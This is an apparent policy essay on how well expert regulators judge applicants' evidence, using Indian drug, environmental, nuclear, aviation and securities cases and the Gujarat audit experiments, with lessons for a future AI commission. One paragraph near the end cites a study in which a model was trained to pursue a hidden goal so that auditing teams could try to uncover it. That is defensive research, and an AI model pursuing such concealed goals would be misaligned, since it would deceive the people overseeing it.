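Indian expert bodies have judged evidence prepared by applicants for decades. The Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO) approves new medicines for the whole country, using data from the manufacturer and sometimes the opinions of outside doctors. The Parliamentary Standing Committee on Health and Family Welfare, a committee of MPs, examined this process in *The Functioning of the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO)* (2012). After press allegations of unlawful approvals, the MPs drew 42 drugs at random from the regulator's list and asked for the paperwork, but did not assess the medicines' scientific merits.

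The ministry couldn't find the files for three of the drugs, all controversial. Among the other 39, the manufacturers of 11 had not run the final-stage Indian trials that the rules required. Officials had approved 25 without an opinion from any medically qualified expert, and 4 of the 25 had no Indian trial either.

Even when experts had sent opinions, some seem not to have written their own letters. Three professors in Delhi, Gulbarga and Kolkata recommended a drug called clevudine in identical words. Three psychiatrists in different cities endorsed another drug in nearly identical letters, all with the same mistake in the regulator's title. For a third drug, the regulator sent its request from Delhi on 9 August 2010, and an expert in Mumbai had apparently received it, reviewed 131 pages and replied by 11 August. In one case, records showed that an official had advised the manufacturer,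 Themis Medicare, to choose the experts itself, collect their opinions and deliver them. The MPs concluded that manufacturers, some officials and some experts were colluding.

An outside expert was supposed to tell the regulator something the manufacturer hadn't. If the manufacturer wrote the expert's letter, the regulator got the manufacturer's opinion twice, and the second copy looked independent. This may have fooled some officials, but obviously not the one who wrote to Themis.

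The waived trials left a different gap, because nobody had the missing information. Between January 2008 and October 2010 the regulator approved 33 drugs without trials on Indian patients. The MPs gave rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug, as an example of why such trials can matter. It reaches far higher levels in the blood of Asian patients and can cause them fatal muscle damage if doctors don't lower the dose. Manufacturers that skipped the trials were supposed to supply safety data after the drugs went on sale. The MPs asked the ministry for these data on four of the drugs, and it couldn't produce any.

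The regulator was also overloaded. Nine senior officers at headquarters handled about 20,000 applications a year, or roughly nine per officer per working day, as well as 700 parliamentary questions and about 150 court cases. This workload may help explain why the regulator approved buclizine as an appetite stimulant for children in 2006. According to the Belgian manufacturer's own data sheet, which it had on file, the risks outweighed the benefits for this use.

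The ministry replied that the law allowed it to waive trials in the public interest, that it did so on technical advice, and that most of the drugs had already been tested in multinational trials covering many ethnic groups. The first two points are weak, since the ministry could not say what counted as the public interest, and the regulator had sought expert opinion on only 5 of the 33 drugs. The MPs checked the third claim against daptomycin, the first drug on the ministry's list. Its trials had recruited 558 people in the United States, South Africa, Europe, Australia and Israel.

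The ministry had a stronger case on staffing. The regulator had permanent staff in only 124 of its 327 approved posts, and the Health Secretary told the MPs that doctors did not want to join. The ministry also had some support for the principle of waiving Indian trials. After the report, the government asked three senior scientists whether approving a foreign drug without an Indian trial could ever be valid. They consulted doctors across the country, who overwhelmingly said yes, under certain conditions.

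Indian officials defended keeping the painkiller nimesulide on sale partly by saying that nobody in India had reported adverse effects. But a World Bank-funded programme to detect side effects had run there from 2004 to 2008 without recording a new one for any drug. MPs sensibly took this as evidence that the programme was missing side effects. If a commission relied on AI companies to report incidents, it would have to ask whether a quarter without reports meant that nothing had happened or that companies had failed to report it.

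The government made several changes, which the MPs reviewed a year later in *Action Taken by the Government on the Recommendations/Observations* (2013). Twelve new advisory committees of medical experts examined drug applications. Members had to declare conflicts of interest, and the regulator published the committees' recommendations online. The regulator also got a new mission statement about protecting public health, replacing the ministry's earlier description of its mission as meeting the "demands and requirements of the pharmaceutical industry".

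The MPs accepted the government's replies to 19 of their recommendations, rejected 46 and were still waiting for 4. They complained that the ministry kept referring proven violations to new committees, and that the inquiry into the officials responsible hadn't started. The regulator can still waive trials, but under clearer conditions. New rules in 2019 set out when it could do so, and in 2024 it named the countries whose approvals could justify a waiver for certain kinds of drug.

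This case counts against the sceptics' premise that judging evidence takes nearly as much skill as producing it. The MPs found all these faults without assessing any trial results. They had the power to demand files, chose them at random, and compared letters side by side. But they could not tell which of the drugs were dangerous, and they would have found much less if the regulator had kept worse records.

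### Bt brinjal

The Genetic Engineering Appraisal Committee, a body under India's environment ministry, decides whether companies can release genetically modified crops. In October 2009 it cleared Bt brinjal, an aubergine with a bacterial gene that makes it toxic to a common insect pest. The developer was Mahyco, an Indian seed company part-owned by Monsanto, and the committee relied largely on tests that Mahyco had run or commissioned.

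The committee had no laboratory of its own, so it could review only the tests that others had done. The main animal feeding studies lasted 90 days, which was too short to show much about the effects of eating the crop for years. Pushpa Bhargava, a molecular biologist whom the Supreme Court had appointed to observe the committee, argued that it had approved the crop without most of the tests he considered necessary.

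For a long time the public could see even less. Greenpeace requested the safety data under India's Right to Information Act, and Mahyco resisted, citing commercial confidentiality. The data became public in 2008, after the Supreme Court intervened. Greenpeace then commissioned a re-analysis from Gilles-Éric Séralini, a French biologist and critic of genetically modified food. He reported statistically significant differences, including in blood chemistry, between animals that had eaten the crop and those that hadn't, and concluded that the crop was not safe to release.

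The committee's experts replied that the differences were within the normal range for the species and did not matter biologically. Defenders also pointed out that public institutions had done some of the studies, and that regulators worldwide expect developers to pay for safety tests.

Statistics alone could not settle the dispute. A feeding study compares dozens of measurements, and even if a crop has no effect, about 5% of the comparisons will look significant at the usual threshold. The differences Séralini found could have been chance or an early sign of harm, and a larger, longer study would have been needed to tell which. His critics had reason to distrust his judgement, and a journal later retracted his best-known study, on modified maize. But his re-analysis showed that a small outside team could go through a developer's raw data in a few months and raise specific questions about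 it.

The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, held public meetings in seven cities and announced a moratorium in February 2010, citing the lack of scientific consensus and independent testing. He also asked India's science academies for their view. Six academies backed a limited release that September, but reporters found that their report contained passages copied from an article by a scientist who was developing modified crops. The academies had to issue a new version.

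Bangladesh approved Bt brinjal in 2013 and its farmers now grow it, so the Indian committee may well have been right about the crop. But it could not convince the minister, because it could offer him only its own reading of the company's tests.

### Environmental clearance

Large mines, dams and airports in India need an environmental clearance. The project's owner hires a consultant to write an impact report, and an Expert Appraisal Committee of up to fifteen members reads it and advises the environment ministry. The consultant is therefore paid by a client who wants the project to go ahead. Ramesh publicly called the reports something of a joke while he was the minister in charge of the system.

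The committee knows the site mostly from the consultant's description, and some consultants have been careless. The report for a bauxite mine in Ratnagiri, on India's tropical west coast, described forests of spruce and birch because its writers had copied from a report on a Russian mine. Local campaigners noticed the error, and an attentive committee member should have too, so the committee's problem was inattention as much as lack of access.

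The airport at Mopa in Goa is a better test, because the missing facts weren't in the paperwork. The ministry cleared the project in 2015. The application form had asked about forests and ecologically sensitive areas within fifteen kilometres of the site, and the state government, as the applicant, had left out some of these areas. A local resident and an environmental group challenged the clearance, and the Supreme Court suspended it in March 2019. The judges found that the committee could not have weighed facts that the applicant had withheld, and that it had given no proper reasons for its advice.

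Goa's government had argued that the committee had examined the project over several meetings, and that the National Green Tribunal, a specialist environmental court, had already upheld the clearance with extra conditions. When the committee reviewed the project again with the missing facts, it still recommended the airport, with more conditions. In January 2020, the Supreme Court allowed work to resume.

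Critics doubt that the committees would ever reject a project. The South Asia Network on Dams, Rivers and People, a campaign group, reported in 2013 that the committee for dams had rejected no projects in almost six years. Defenders reply that committees often send weak applications back for further study and attach conditions to those they approve, so a count of rejections understates their influence. They also note that consultants now need accreditation, and that the ministry can cancel a clearance if the applicant concealed information.

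Grossman's and Milgrom's models would predict fuller disclosure on Mopa's application form, because it asked a direct question and the applicant risked losing the clearance by hiding the answer. But the models assume that the reader takes an omission to mean the worst, and the committee seems to have taken it to mean that there was nothing to report. An AI commission could make the models' assumption a rule, treating any question that a developer leaves blank as if the answer were the most alarming one. It would need such a rule more than the appraisal committees do, because people living near Mopa could see the forests for themselves, while almost nobody outside a developer can see an unreleased model.

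## How many expert staff a regulator needs

India's environmental appraisal committees have up to fifteen experts each but hardly anyone to inspect forests in person. Sceptics expect an AI commission to have a similar shortage, because governments won't pay enough to hire people who can judge frontier developers' claims.

That worry combines separate questions about how many members a commission has, how many staff it employs, what those staff know and how long they stay. Members sign the commission's verdicts, but staff do most of the work behind them. TRAI, the Indian telecoms regulator, can have at most five members, including its chair, and employs about 300 people. Expertise and retention matter as well as staff numbers. Three hundred generalists may know less about pathogens than two microbiologists, and the regulator loses that expertise if both microbiologists leave.

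### The reactor panel

For almost seventy years, the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has been legally required to review applications to build and run nuclear reactors. It has up to fifteen members, who may each work no more than 130 days a year. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) gives figures for fiscal year 2023, when the committee had twelve members, wrote 22 reports and cost $5.4 million. Twelve members working 130 days each would do about as much work as six or seven full-time employees. The members cost $836,000, while the 23 permanent staff, who organise meetings and prepare members for technical discussions, cost nearly $4 million.

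The panel relies on the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had nearly 3,000 employees in 2023, so its example doesn't show that a few dozen people can oversee a dangerous industry on their own. NRC staff first check a design against the regulations and write a draft safety evaluation. The panel works from that draft and, without repeating the compliance check, considers whether the whole argument holds together and what the staff have missed. For the eight combined licences (permission to build and run a plant) that the NRC has issued since 2000, the average wait was 85 months, of which the panel's review took about two and a half.

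The review of the Grand Gulf site in Mississippi shows how the two groups divide the work. The panel asked the NRC's staff to be more explicit about the danger from explosions in transport accidents on the river. The staff asked the applicant for more information and analysis, and put the results in their final evaluation. The panel noticed the gap, but filling it required people with the time and authority to press the applicant.

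The panel does find important problems. In 2020 it judged that a small reactor designed by the company NuScale could operate safely, but it flagged several unresolved issues, including boron dilution. Boron in the cooling water absorbs neutrons, and if the water loses too much of it, a reactor that has shut down can start up again. NuScale changed the design to deal with the issues before applying for approval of a more powerful version in 2022. So a dozen part-timers can improve on the work of a large agency and a specialist company, which is evidence against the view that judging a safety claim takes nearly as much skill as producing it.

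Long service also helps. Members serve four-year terms, and the law sets no limit on how many they can serve. When Westinghouse submitted its AP1000 reactor in 2002, the panel had already reviewed the smaller AP600, so it could concentrate on what the extra power changed. It still discussed the design at 19 meetings. A commission reviewing Mythos 5.2 would similarly benefit from members who had reviewed Mythos 5.1.

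The government did not take the panel's advice seriously until Congress wrote the panel into law. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. The panel warned in an internal report that the application did not contain enough information to tell whether the reactor could run safely. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, granted a conditional permit anyway. The next year Congress made the panel's reviews compulsory and its reports public. The Michigan reactor opened, and in 1966 part of its fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant.

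The panel reported that the NRC would fully adopt about 85% of its 2023 recommendations and partly adopt the rest. That is impressive, but it measures agreement, not whether the panel was right, and Bowen and colleagues are friendly judges, since one of them, Meserve, used to chair the NRC. A May 2025 executive order from the Trump administration told the NRC to cut the panel's functions to the legal minimum, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page. A bill described by Rep. Harshbarger's office would let the NRC decide which licence applications the panel reviews. Bowen and colleagues would also drop unnecessary reviews, but they would let the panel choose which ones. This seems clearly better, because an agency whose evaluation is weak should not decide whether anyone checks it.

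If a country copied the panel without the agency, the panel's twelve eminent members would have no draft evaluation to review. For an AI commission, the closest substitute would be the developer's own system card.

### Empty posts

Indian regulators often have fewer staff than their own governments think they need. Most of the available counts are a few years old and come from different years, so they are better evidence of a general shortage than of which regulators are worst off now.

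| Body | Date | Approved posts | Filled posts | Share filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug regulator (CDSCO) | 2012 | 327 | 124 | 38% |
| Competition Commission | December 2019 | 195 | 123 | 63% |
| Aviation regulator (DGCA), technical posts | August 2025 | 1,063 | 553 | 52% |
| Aviation regulator (DGCA), all posts | December 2025 | 1,630 | 829 | 51% |

India's Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA) licenses pilots and inspects airlines. In August 2025, a parliamentary committee reviewing aviation safety reported that the DGCA was short of technical staff and described a "dangerous gap between de jure compliance and de facto safety reality", according to The Wire. The committee also doubted the quality of the DGCA's audits, partly because the agency had too few qualified people, Deccan Herald reported.

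The government disagreed. A minister told Parliament that the DGCA was still carrying out its annual surveillance plan and that the vacancies had not affected it, according to Outlook Business' *DGCA, BCAS, AAI have 4,291 vacant posts*. India had also scored about 86% for safety oversight in a 2022 audit by the UN's aviation agency, up from 70% four years earlier. But a regulator can complete its plan by setting a modest one or inspecting quickly, and the UN's audit mostly examines whether a country has the right laws and procedures. The MPs complained that India had those and kept seeing the same hazards. Neither side published data that would settle the dispute, such as how many faults inspections find with and without a qualified engineer doing them.

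The 52% figure also looks worse than it is, because the government created 426 of the technical posts between 2022 and 2024, as The Wire reported. Without them there would have been 637, and the 553 people in place would have filled 87%. The government decided that the DGCA needed many more experts and then couldn't recruit them, so the figure doesn't mean that half the experts left. When the minister answered, 14 people had been recruited in 2025. He said the reasons for the shortfall included too few replies to advertisements and successful candidates who never turned up.

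The MPs blamed "an ineffective recruitment model". The DGCA cannot hire its own regular staff freely, and the committee recommended a specialised recruitment system, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*. The DGCA has partly got round the problem for 102 flight inspectors, who are pilots, by hiring them on contract instead of giving them ordinary civil service posts. In December 2025 it planned more short-term hiring, according to The Federal's *Air safety at risk*. Contracts fill posts, but they don't build the kind of memory that helped the reactor panel with the AP1000. Nearly 45% of the DGCA's technical staff are on loan from other bodies, according to *House Panel Raises Alarm on India's Air Safety*, a digest of the review by the coaching firm Vajiram and Ravi.

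In 2017 an expert panel chaired by the banker Uday Kotak found that SEBI, India's securities regulator, had 780 staff, while the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had 4,554, as Choudhary reported in *Market regulator severely understaffed*. SEBI had one employee for every six listed companies, compared with one per company at the SEC. The SEC's department for handling companies' filings had fifteen times as many people as SEBI's. The panel mainly asked for teams that mixed data scientists, accountants, corporate lawyers and software engineers, and for staff exchanges with private firms, rather than for more of the same staff.

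SEBI has since grown, reaching about 1,000 officers by 2024. That year, roughly half of them signed a letter to the finance ministry complaining about how their managers treated them. SEBI's ratio of staff to companies is still far below America's, but the ratio is a crude guide because many companies on Indian exchanges have shares that barely trade and need little supervision.

The Competition Commission's 72 vacancies in 2019 contributed to a large backlog of cases, according to HRKatha's *Serious vacancies in critical government organisations come to light* (2019). Yet in October 2022 the commission fined Google about Rs 13 billion for abusing its control of Android phones. An appeal tribunal upheld the fine the next year but struck out some of the accompanying orders. Google complained that the investigators had copied passages from a European ruling, which the commission's lawyer denied.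 With fewer than 200 approved posts, the commission could evidently take on a technology giant, but not keep up with the rest of its work as well.

### The atomic energy board

The Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB), which oversees nuclear and radiation safety in India, has long had access to some of the country's best nuclear scientists, but the problem was who employed them.

The government created the board in 1983 by executive order. It reported to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chair also ran the Department of Atomic Energy, which owned the reactors. The board had too few specialists of its own, so it relied on the department's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre for technical support and drew most outside members of its review committees from the department's institutions. A. Gopalakrishnan, who chaired the board in the 1990s, later wrote that about 95% of the people on its evaluation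 committees were on the department's payroll. He said the department used this to soften the board's findings and postpone repairs.

Scientists still on the department's payroll could not be independent of it. The department had trained nearly all the reactor physicists, so its defenders could fairly argue that the board had to recruit from among them, but those it had trained and did not employ could have been independent.

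In 2012 India's Comptroller and Auditor General, the government's auditor, reported that the board could not make its own rules and that the maximum fine for some violations was Rs 500, then about $9. The board had not written the national radiation safety policy that its founding order had asked for. About 91% of the country's medical X-ray units, some 52,000 machines, were operating without registration, and the board had missed about 85% of its inspections of industrial radiography and radiotherapy units. Borrowed scientists could spend a few days on a committee reviewing a reactor design, but they were not going to visit thousands of clinics. For that the board needed many ordinary inspectors of its own.

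Parliament finally gave the board a statutory basis in December 2025, in the SHANTI Act, which also opened nuclear power to private companies. Critics object that the Atomic Energy Commission still sets up the committee that proposes the board's members. The law alone can't produce independent specialists. Because the department's own companies will now have private competitors, the board's old links with the department will be less of a conflict of interest in some cases and more of one in others.

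### What AI bodies can pay

An AI developer's staff are much harder for a regulator to match than an airline's. OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people. The Wall Street Journal estimated OpenAI's average stock-based pay in 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee, and Anthropic has advertised safety research jobs with salaries starting around $350,000. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

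The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year. In 2025 it reported more than 100 technical staff, and it has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000, which is generous for the British civil service but modest compared with what the developers pay. The US center, which the Trump administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). A temporary loan brought this year's total to about $15 million.

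IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated in May 2026 that the center would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and $84 million to do everything the government had asked of it. IFP assumed that each specialist would earn $195,200, close to the top of the ordinary federal scale, and cost about $350,000 with overheads. After computing and contracts, the two budgets would pay for roughly 60 and 200 people respectively. IFP expects that tests, once built, could run for many years without major updates. That seems optimistic given how quickly models outgrow tests, so the real cost is probably higher. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) argues for at least $100 million.

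Money aside, the US center has hired surprisingly well. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Its problems have come from the rest of the government. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His replacement lasted a few months, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models.

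The UK institute has over three times the center's staff, and more of its findings are published. In the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable and Mythos, OpenAI and Anthropic each listed several vulnerabilities that the institute had found and none that the center had found. The larger staff probably explains part of the difference. But the center may have reported its findings only to officials, so the cards are not a reliable comparison of skill.

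The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but the office also promotes AI research and use, and only some of its staff work on the safety of frontier models. Many of its technical specialists are contract agents on EU pay scales, which are too low to match the salaries AI developers pay.

India is far behind all three. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in 2024, allotted about Rs 205 million over five years to "safe and trusted AI", the part of the programme that includes the IndiaAI Safety Institute. That is about Rs 41 million a year, or 2% of what TRAI spends, though the figure may have risen since. The institute works through a network of universities and other partners rather than a single staffed laboratory. As late as October 2026, the Hindustan Times ran an opinion piece headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

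### The case against blaming ignorance

Jaitly and Shah (2026), in *Regulation in India*, mostly reject the assumption behind all of this, that regulators fail because they lack experts. They write that officials at Indian regulators often know their industries well but tend to lack an understanding of public economics. SEBI's staff, for example, know the securities markets. With 300 employees and Rs 2 billion a year, TRAI is so much stronger than the research groups that try to advise it that outsiders can hardly keep up with its output.

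Jaitly and Shah argue that failure begins with the law that creates the regulator. If the law sets vague goals and grants sweeping powers, with no duty to give reasons or weigh costs, officials can act arbitrarily with few consequences for themselves. Most will then take the easy course, and their ability to investigate and argue weakens from lack of use. One sign is that regulators' orders often fail on appeal for poor reasoning or unfair procedure. Teaching officials more about their industry won't help, because ignorance didn't cause the bad orders. They would instead change the law to require narrow goals, a majority of independent private citizens on the board, separate people to investigate and to judge, and published reasons for every decision. They also warn that many Indian boards are in practice "polite lunches with eminent people", which is a risk for any expert commission.

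Aviation gives some support to the view that a regulator's experts need to be independent as well as numerous. In July 2026 the Indian government rebuked the DGCA, its aviation regulator, over conflicts of interest, according to Hindustan Times' *Exclusive-India rebukes its aviation watchdog over conflict-of-interest lapses, documents show* (2026). Filling every vacancy at the DGCA would not have fixed that. The atomic energy board also supports this view, since it had plenty of expert advice, but from people whose employer gave them a conflict of interest.

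Others who study Indian regulators disagree about how much expertise they have. In the Centre for Policy Research's *Know Your Regulator* (2023), the law professor Abha Yadav writes that regulators typically recruit from a common pool of generalists, and another contributor notes that most real estate regulators are former civil servants. Both views may be right about different people. The retired official who chairs a regulator is often a generalist, while staff who have spent fifteen years on telecoms tariffs are specialists.

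Jaitly and Shah's argument is also weaker for AI than for securities. They worry mainly about regulators that meddle too much, telling firms what to make and how. An AI commission could fail that way, but the sceptics fear that it would approve a dangerous model because nobody on its staff could recognise the danger. Better incentives make people use the knowledge they have, but don't give them expertise they lack, such as in virology. SEBI could recruit from a large domestic finance industry, whereas India has no leading frontier developer whose former employees a commission could hire. Jaitly and Shah do think hiring matters, but they locate the problem in the government's usual personnel rules. Their list of what a good regulator needs includes freedom from those rules "to attract requisite technical expertise".

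There is little hard evidence on how much of a regulator's failure comes from its staffing and how much from the law it works under. Krishnan (2024) points out in *Building State Capacity in Regulation Through Performance Evaluation of Regulators* that Indian law requires audits of regulators' accounts but not of their performance. India's insolvency board is the only Indian regulator that has commissioned and published an independent evaluation of its work.

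### Pay rules or numbers

Pay and hiring rules seem to limit how many scarce specialists a regulator can employ well before the number of approved posts does. The DGCA got 426 new technical posts and could not fill them. The drug regulator had the same trouble with doctors. SEBI is the main exception, and it pays better than ordinary government departments. Vacancy figures don't show how much of the problem is low pay and how much is slow recruitment, but an AI commission under normal civil service rules would have both problems. India's most senior civil servant earns Rs 250,000 a month before allowances, the top of the government pay scale. That is a little over $30,000 a year, or about what a well-paid researcher at a developer earns in a month. SEBI's chair gets more than twice the civil service maximum, so exceptions are possible.

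A regulator runs short of staff first in routine work. A few physicists, however brilliant, cannot inspect 50,000 X-ray machines. An AI commission would have much less routine work, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. But if it also had to inspect every hospital and bank that used their models, it would soon be as overstretched as the atomic energy board was in 2012.

The number of expert staff a regulator needs depends on whether someone else has already done the first review. The reactor panel can work with twelve part-time members and 23 staff because thousands of people at the NRC work on the application before and after it does. An AI commission in India would have no such agency to rely on, so it would have to do the first review itself. It would need experts in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity, machine learning and the auditing of company records, with at least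 two or three in each field so that one resignation didn't leave a field uncovered. Engineers to run the tests and some lawyers would bring the total to around 50 or 60, about the size of IFP's minimal center. This is a rough estimate for a body that checks a few claims well. The think tank's full version, with about 200 people, would still count as a small commission.

The American and British bodies have hired people whom developers would gladly employ, at a fraction of the developers' pay, so the sceptics are wrong that no small public body can recruit such people. Whether these bodies can keep them for long is less certain. The British institute is only three years old, and the American center has lost several people, though some of them probably left because of politics. The sceptics are right about India under its present rules, but not because of money. TRAI's Rs 2 billion a year is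 around $20 million, not far short of the $26 million for a minimal American center. That is about $70,000 for each of its 300 employees, including rent and all other expenses. The same sum would pay for fewer than 60 specialists at American rates, or rather more at Indian rates if some were willing to come home for less.

The government already has a model for changing the rules in a proposal for aviation. The proposal, which was before it in October 2026, would replace the DGCA with an authority that recruits its own staff and controls its own money, including a levy of Rs 15 on each passenger, according to Hindustan Times' *DGCA should be turned independent, with own money and hiring* (2026). At 300 million passengers a year, which India expects to pass by 2030, the levy would raise Rs 4.5 billion, more than twice TRAI's spending. An AI commission could instead charge developers a fee,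 provided that Parliament set the amount and developers could not stop paying if they disliked a verdict.

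## Borrowing judgement from outside assessors and foreign regulators

A commission of 50 or 60 people could do more if it paid outside firms to test models or accepted tests that a foreign government had already run. Sceptics object that none of these testers would be independent of the developers. Some of the best evidence on auditor independence comes from textile mills in western India, where economists measured what happened when auditors stopped depending on the companies they audited.

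### The Gujarat audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state's more polluting plants to get an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose a certified firm as its auditor and paid the fee. The auditor had to visit three times a year, sample the waste water and boiler smoke, and report the readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. To limit conflicts of interest, the court barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

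These safeguards did not work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid 24,000 on average. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The board's staff knew the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them.

In 2009 the researchers and the board changed the system for about half of the 473 plants due for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, choosing them at random. At those plants:

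- The researchers assigned the auditor by lottery.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within two weeks or so. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

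The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of these plants without warning the auditors. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for dust in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, a narrow band where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean.

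| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that engineers found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though the assigned auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit. Some firms worked for both groups of plants in the same year, and they reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. So the reform did not work only by attracting more honest firms.

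The plants with assigned auditors then polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because the board rarely took its harshest measures, such as cutting off electricity, against plants slightly over the limit. The average effect was also partly due to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

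Since the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They doubt higher fees alone would have done much, because an unsupervised auditor could keep the extra money. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if the engineers started colluding with the auditors.

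Gujarat adopted most of the package in 2015. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, plants still pay for their audits, but the fee is now fixed and software assigns the auditor instead of the plant choosing one. Academic auditors recheck some of the work, according to 3ie, which funded the evaluation.

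National rules that the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August also require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. If an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails. Two law students point out in Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* that nobody has to publish the audit reports, so outsiders may never learn about such a disagreement.

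### Extra inspections

The same economists also tested whether the board would do better if it inspected more often. They roughly doubled inspections at half of 960 plants, from about two a year to four. Recently retired board staff made the extra visits (3ie, 2019), and the researchers required the board to assign them at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the plants inspected more often complied only slightly better than the rest.

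The board's inspectors had been choosing their targets well. Half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections the board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. But the board's information was still poor, and better monitoring would have reduced pollution further.

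The lottery helped in the audit experiment because it took a decision away from the plants, which wanted lenient auditors. The inspection lottery did not help in the same way because it overrode officials who were trying to find the worst polluters and were fairly good at it. An AI commission should therefore never let a developer choose its assessor or the tests the assessor examines. But when the commission's staff have good reason to suspect a particular claim, they should send the assessor there instead of drawing lots. A commission that hired assessors without knowing which claims looked weak would waste much of their time.

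### Would it work for AI?

Some AI tests are easier to repeat than a smoke reading. The smoke from a boiler changes from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so a second team can ask it the same questions a month later. If the commission paid for a fifth of the tests to be repeated, as in Gujarat, assessors would have a reason to do the original tests properly.

The more important claims are harder to evaluate. If a second group of chemists rated Mythos 5.1's help with a weapons plan lower than the first group did, both groups might be honest. The commission would have no measurement as solid as the engineers' dust reading for deciding which group to reward for accuracy. It also has no equivalent of the legal limit for dust.

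A commission could instead test assessors before hiring them, using a problem whose answer it already knows. The economist David Rahman, cited by Duflo and colleagues, suggested secretly changing something and seeing whether the monitor reports it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three succeeded. The team that failed could use the model but could not see its internals or training data. However, an assessor who finds a planted fault may still miss one that nobody planted.

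The lottery would be harder to copy. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the sample, and more firms wanted to join the new scheme than it had room for. Far fewer organisations can assess frontier AI developers. They also need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work, so changing assessors every year would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need this kind of preparation. The commission could itself pick each developer's assessor and change it every few years.

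### The stock exchange and its auditors

The securities regulator, SEBI, has tried something closer to the old Gujarat system. In 2015 a whistleblower complained to SEBI that the National Stock Exchange (NSE), India's largest, was giving some brokers its price data before others. NSE lets brokers put their servers next to its own computers, an arrangement called co-location. At the time, its system sent each price update to the connected brokers one after another, so a broker that logged in early to a lightly used server could see prices a moment before its rivals.

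SEBI set up an expert committee, which raised concerns about the system and possible collusion. According to a later SEBI order, SEBI then advised NSE's board to commission a forensic investigation by an outside firm, and the board appointed Deloitte. NSE was therefore Deloitte's client in an inquiry into whether NSE's own staff had helped brokers cheat, and it presumably paid for the work.

Deloitte still reported damaging facts. NSE employees had been assigning brokers to servers by hand and had told some brokers which server was least busy, according to Businessworld's *Sebi's Sins*. An auditor has reasons to be honest even when the suspect is paying, if it has a big reputation to protect and a regulator is waiting for its report. But a lawyer who tried to join the later appeal argued that Deloitte and SEBI's committee had both found NSE uncooperative, and that SEBI should have investigated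 the exchange itself. The appeal tribunal ruled that he had no standing, so it did not decide whether he was right. Its order is attached to NSE's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of Listing Regulations, 2015* (2023).

In April 2019 SEBI ordered NSE to give up about Rs 6.2 billion plus interest and barred it from the securities market for six months. Two former chief executives had to return a quarter of their salaries for certain years. SEBI dropped the case against 14 other people.

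In January 2023 the tribunal set aside the Rs 6.2 billion order. A SEBI official had cleared NSE of breaking SEBI's regulations, and the tribunal decided that a lack of due diligence did not justify taking the exchange's profits, as Bar and Bench's *NSE co-location scam* reported. It upheld the six-month ban and an order for regular audits of NSE's systems, according to Fortune India. In a related case about an unauthorised fast connection between two exchanges, it cancelled or reduced the penalties on 19 parties. The Supreme Court refused to suspend the main ruling but told SEBI to refund Rs 3 billion while it appealed. In September 2024 SEBI itself cleared NSE and its former officials of colluding with brokers.

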